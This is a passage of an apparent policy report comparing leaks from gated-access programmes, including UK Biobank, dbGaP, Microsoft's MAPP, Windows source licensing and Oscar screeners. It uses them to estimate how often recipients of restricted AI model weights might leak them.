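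In March 2026, Collins told participants there had been no data breach and there was no cause for concern. A month later, an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. According to UK Biobank's oversight committee (2026), staff looked through more than 160 listings and found three that seemed to offer participants' data. Alibaba removed them, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought anything.

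UK Biobank could trace the data because it gives each project different codes for the same participants, which work much like a recipient fingerprint. It wrote to three Chinese institutions within three days of the tip. The lead scientists at two hospitals each said that the culprit was not registered on the project and had used a registered colleague's account. One culprit was a postgraduate and the other a temporary employee.

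The remaining listing shows that a match can mislead. A screenshot in it contained codes issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. But when the hospital obtained the dataset from the seller, the data matched a different project, at a hospital in Shanghai. UK Biobank could not explain the screenshot and banned the Beijing hospital and its partner while it continued to investigate.

These people took the data from a hosted platform. UK Biobank had stopped most downloads in 2024 and moved researchers to its own cloud service, but they still needed to export their results. Nothing checked whether a file labelled as results contained participants' records. Checking by hand would take about 80 full-time staff, so UK Biobank had been planning an automated system. A developer that hosts a model has a similar problem, because it can keep the weights on its servers but has to send the model's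 answers to users.

The consequences fell mostly on people who had done nothing wrong. UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April and emailed 28,582 researchers, some of whom then missed thesis and funding deadlines. It expected to reopen the platform in early May. On 22 October it was still waiting for official approval, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's notice for a December meeting, *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), describes a staged reopening.

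### Vulnerability details at Microsoft

The closest parallel to gating a model that can hack is the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which began in 2008. Microsoft tells security companies about flaws in its software shortly before it releases the fixes, so their products can block attacks from the day the fixes come out. Around 100 companies take part. They must make defensive products and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

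In March 2012, Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in Remote Desktop, a Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere. Within days, attack code appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised in it data he had written to demonstrate the flaw. That May, Microsoft announced that it had expelled a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its agreement with Microsoft.

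Microsoft has not publicly confirmed another breach, but at least two more are suspected. In February 2021 it gave partners demonstration code for flaws in its Exchange email software, and attackers were soon using tools that reportedly resembled it. In July 2025, Microsoft briefed partners on flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, and attackers began exploiting them the day before it released the first fixes. They broke into roughly 400 organisations. A leak from a partner would explain the timing, though the attackers could also have found the flaws independently.

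Microsoft responded by no longer giving demonstration code to partners in countries, including China, that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. These partners now get a written description when the fix is published. A harsher contract would have achieved little, since a company that has to choose between Microsoft's terms and its own government's orders will probably obey the government.

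### Windows source code

Microsoft has also long let selected companies, governments and universities see parts of the Windows source code, the human-readable instructions from which it builds the system. In February 2004, a substantial portion of the code for Windows 2000 and Windows NT 4 appeared on file-sharing networks. The archive contained files left over from work on a computer at Mainsoft, a licensee that helped Windows programs run on other systems. Those files linked the copy to Mainsoft without the need for an inserted fingerprint.

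The files could be traced to Mainsoft but not to a person. The company said it would cooperate with the investigation, and nobody appears to have been charged with the original leak. Within days of the leak, someone used the code to find a flaw in an old version of Internet Explorer.

The person who went to prison, William Genovese of Connecticut, was not part of the programme. He had downloaded the code, offered copies on his website and sold one for $20 to an investigator working for Microsoft. He argued that code already circulating online could not be a trade secret. A federal judge refused to dismiss the charge, partly because Genovese had himself described the code as stolen and suggested that others would have trouble finding it. He pleaded guilty and received a two-year sentence in 2006. Prosecutors could therefore prosecute a reseller after a leak, but by then the code had been public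 for months.

### Oscar screeners

Film studios send screeners, or advance copies, to people who vote on awards. In the 2003–04 season, the roughly 5,800 Oscar voters had to sign a pledge not to share their tapes, and each tape carried an individual watermark.

In January 2004, a copy of *Something's Gotta Give* appeared online with a watermark that led to the actor Carmine Caridi. For years, Caridi had been sending tapes to Russell Sprague, an acquaintance in Illinois, who copied them. The Academy expelled Caridi, and a court ordered him to pay Warner Bros. $300,000. The FBI arrested Sprague, who pleaded guilty to copyright infringement.

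Screeners kept leaking despite the highly visible warning of Caridi's expulsion. The writer Andy Baio has tracked every Oscar-nominated film since 2003. In 2009, five years after the expulsion, 23 of the 26 nominees were available online in DVD quality on the day of the nominations, though some of those copies came from discs already on sale. Leaks from screeners became less common in the following decade. Baio's counts are compatible with nearly all voters keeping their promise, because with 5,800 recipients, a film has a 50% chance of leaking even if each recipient has only a 1 in 8,400 chance of leaking it.

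Watermarks did not always identify who was responsible. In December 2015, a screener of *The Hateful Eight* leaked, and investigators reportedly traced it to a copy sent to the film executive Andrew Kosove. He said he had never seen the disc, which an assistant had signed for. The Academy later stopped distributing discs and moved its voters to a streaming service.

### The five programmes compared

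| Programme | Recipients | Known violations | How they came to light | Heaviest known penalty for a recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dbGaP, to July 2018 | Over 3,300 investigators | 38, of which 3 were recipients giving data to outsiders | Often self-reports or NIH's own checks | Six months' suspension |
| UK Biobank | 28,582 researchers | 80 removal notices in six months; 3 sale listings | Scans of code-sharing sites; an anonymous tip | Ban on the institution |
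| MAPP | About 100 companies | 1 confirmed, at least 2 suspected | Attack code like the material shared | Expulsion |
| Windows source code | Not public | 1 leak traced to a licensee | Files in the leaked archive | None known |
| Oscar screeners | About 5,800 voters in 2004 | Repeated leaks, in most years | Copies online, traced by watermark | Expulsion and $300,000 |

Ranking the programmes by these rates would mean little because the recipients and periods differ. A MAPP recipient is a company with many employees, while an Oscar voter is one person, and the periods range from six months to nearly two decades.

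### Carelessness and intent

In the two research programmes, recipients exposed data by accident far more often than they tried to profit from them. UK Biobank sent 80 removal notices in half a year, while only three sale listings were found in 14 years of sharing. Several notices may concern the same researcher, but the difference is too large for that to explain it. No dbGaP case up to 2018 describes a recipient selling data.

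Carelessness also includes failing to delete data. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download UK Biobank's data before 2024, and about 700 have not confirmed that they deleted them, despite reminders. Most of these have probably deleted the data and neglected the paperwork, but UK Biobank cannot tell which ones still have the files, and its committee now wants audits. A developer whose contract requires deletion should expect similar problems unless it checks that recipients comply.

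UK Biobank prevents accidental leaks mainly by removing opportunities for them, an approach that doesn't depend on researchers fearing a lawsuit. Researchers who work on its platform have no local files to post by mistake. Those who publish code must first run it through a checking tool and declare their accounts on code-sharing sites, under UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories*.

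Accidents of this kind are less likely with large models. A recipient can leave a spreadsheet in a folder of code without noticing, but the smallest LLaMA takes up about 13 gigabytes, and GitHub rejects ordinary files of more than 100 megabytes. Access keys are easier to leak by accident because they are a single line of text. Someone can also copy weights from a poorly protected server without the recipient noticing, as with the compromised servers that held NIH's data.

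Deliberate leaks more often involved someone whom the programme had not approved. UK Biobank had never approved the postgraduate or the temporary worker, and Sprague had never been an Academy member. Each got access through an approved person who shared a login or a tape. The people who caused the harm were therefore never vetted, although vetting did ensure that somebody could be held responsible.

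### Violations that nobody finds

All these counts are minimums, but some are closer to the true number than others. A film posted online is easy to find, so Baio's figures probably include nearly every public leak of a nominated film, whether or not a voter admits to it. NIH's figures depend much more on scientists' honesty, so they would miss one who quietly gave a colleague a copy.

UK Biobank already scanned code-sharing sites daily and paid a company to monitor the wider internet, but neither found the Xianyu listings. The independent expert on its review said UK Biobank might never have known about them without the tip. Someone who sold the data privately would have been even harder to catch. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, concludes from the case that checking applicants before they get access is not enough, and that oversight has to continue for as long as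 they have the data.

A programme can also find more violations because it has started looking for them. UK Biobank's 80 notices followed both the introduction of automated searches and pressure from journals to publish code. An outsider therefore needs to know whether a developer that reports no leaks is well run or is not checking for them.

### Where the parallels fail

| Material | Value to outsiders | Use of a partial copy | Harm from one leak |
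|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic and health data | Low for most people, high for some companies and governments | Considerable, since each record is informative | Loss of participants' privacy and trust |
| Vulnerability details | Very high until users install the repair | A hint may be enough | Hundreds of break-ins within days |
| Source code | High for competitors and hackers | Enough to find some flaws | Lasting, but limited by later repairs |
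| Films before release | High for the public, for a few months | Very little | Lost sales |
| Weights of a strong model | High until a similar model is free | Very little, if whole layers are missing | Lasting access for anyone with the hardware |

The dbGaP rate probably underestimates how often a sought-after model would leak. Few people outside science want a table of genetic variants, and an approved scientist gains nothing by posting one. There was similarly little demand for OPT-175B from people who couldn't run it. Film screeners are a closer comparison to LLaMA, because many people wanted the films and one complete copy was enough to supply everyone. But a screener couldn't help an attacker break into a hospital, so voters may have taken their pledge less seriously than an engineer would take an agreement about a dangerous model.

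UK Biobank's sellers could offer a useful extract after exporting only some tables, whereas someone stealing model weights has to move nearly the whole file. A developer is therefore more likely to notice an unusual transfer if the weights are on a machine it can monitor. The file's size gives no protection once a recipient has legitimately downloaded all the weights.

MAPP is the best guide to how organisations behave when the material is dangerous and some governments want it. One confirmed breach among about 100 partners in 18 years is roughly 0.06% per partner per year. At that rate, fifty organisations, about as many as had access to Claude Mythos Preview, would have about a 3% chance of at least one breach in a year, or 8% if both suspected cases were real. These are rough estimates from very few events, and they leave out breaches that nobody noticed. MAPP partners also receive briefings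 on single flaws, most of which lose their value within weeks. A model that can find new flaws gives a dishonest recipient, or a government with power over one, a much stronger reason to break the rules.
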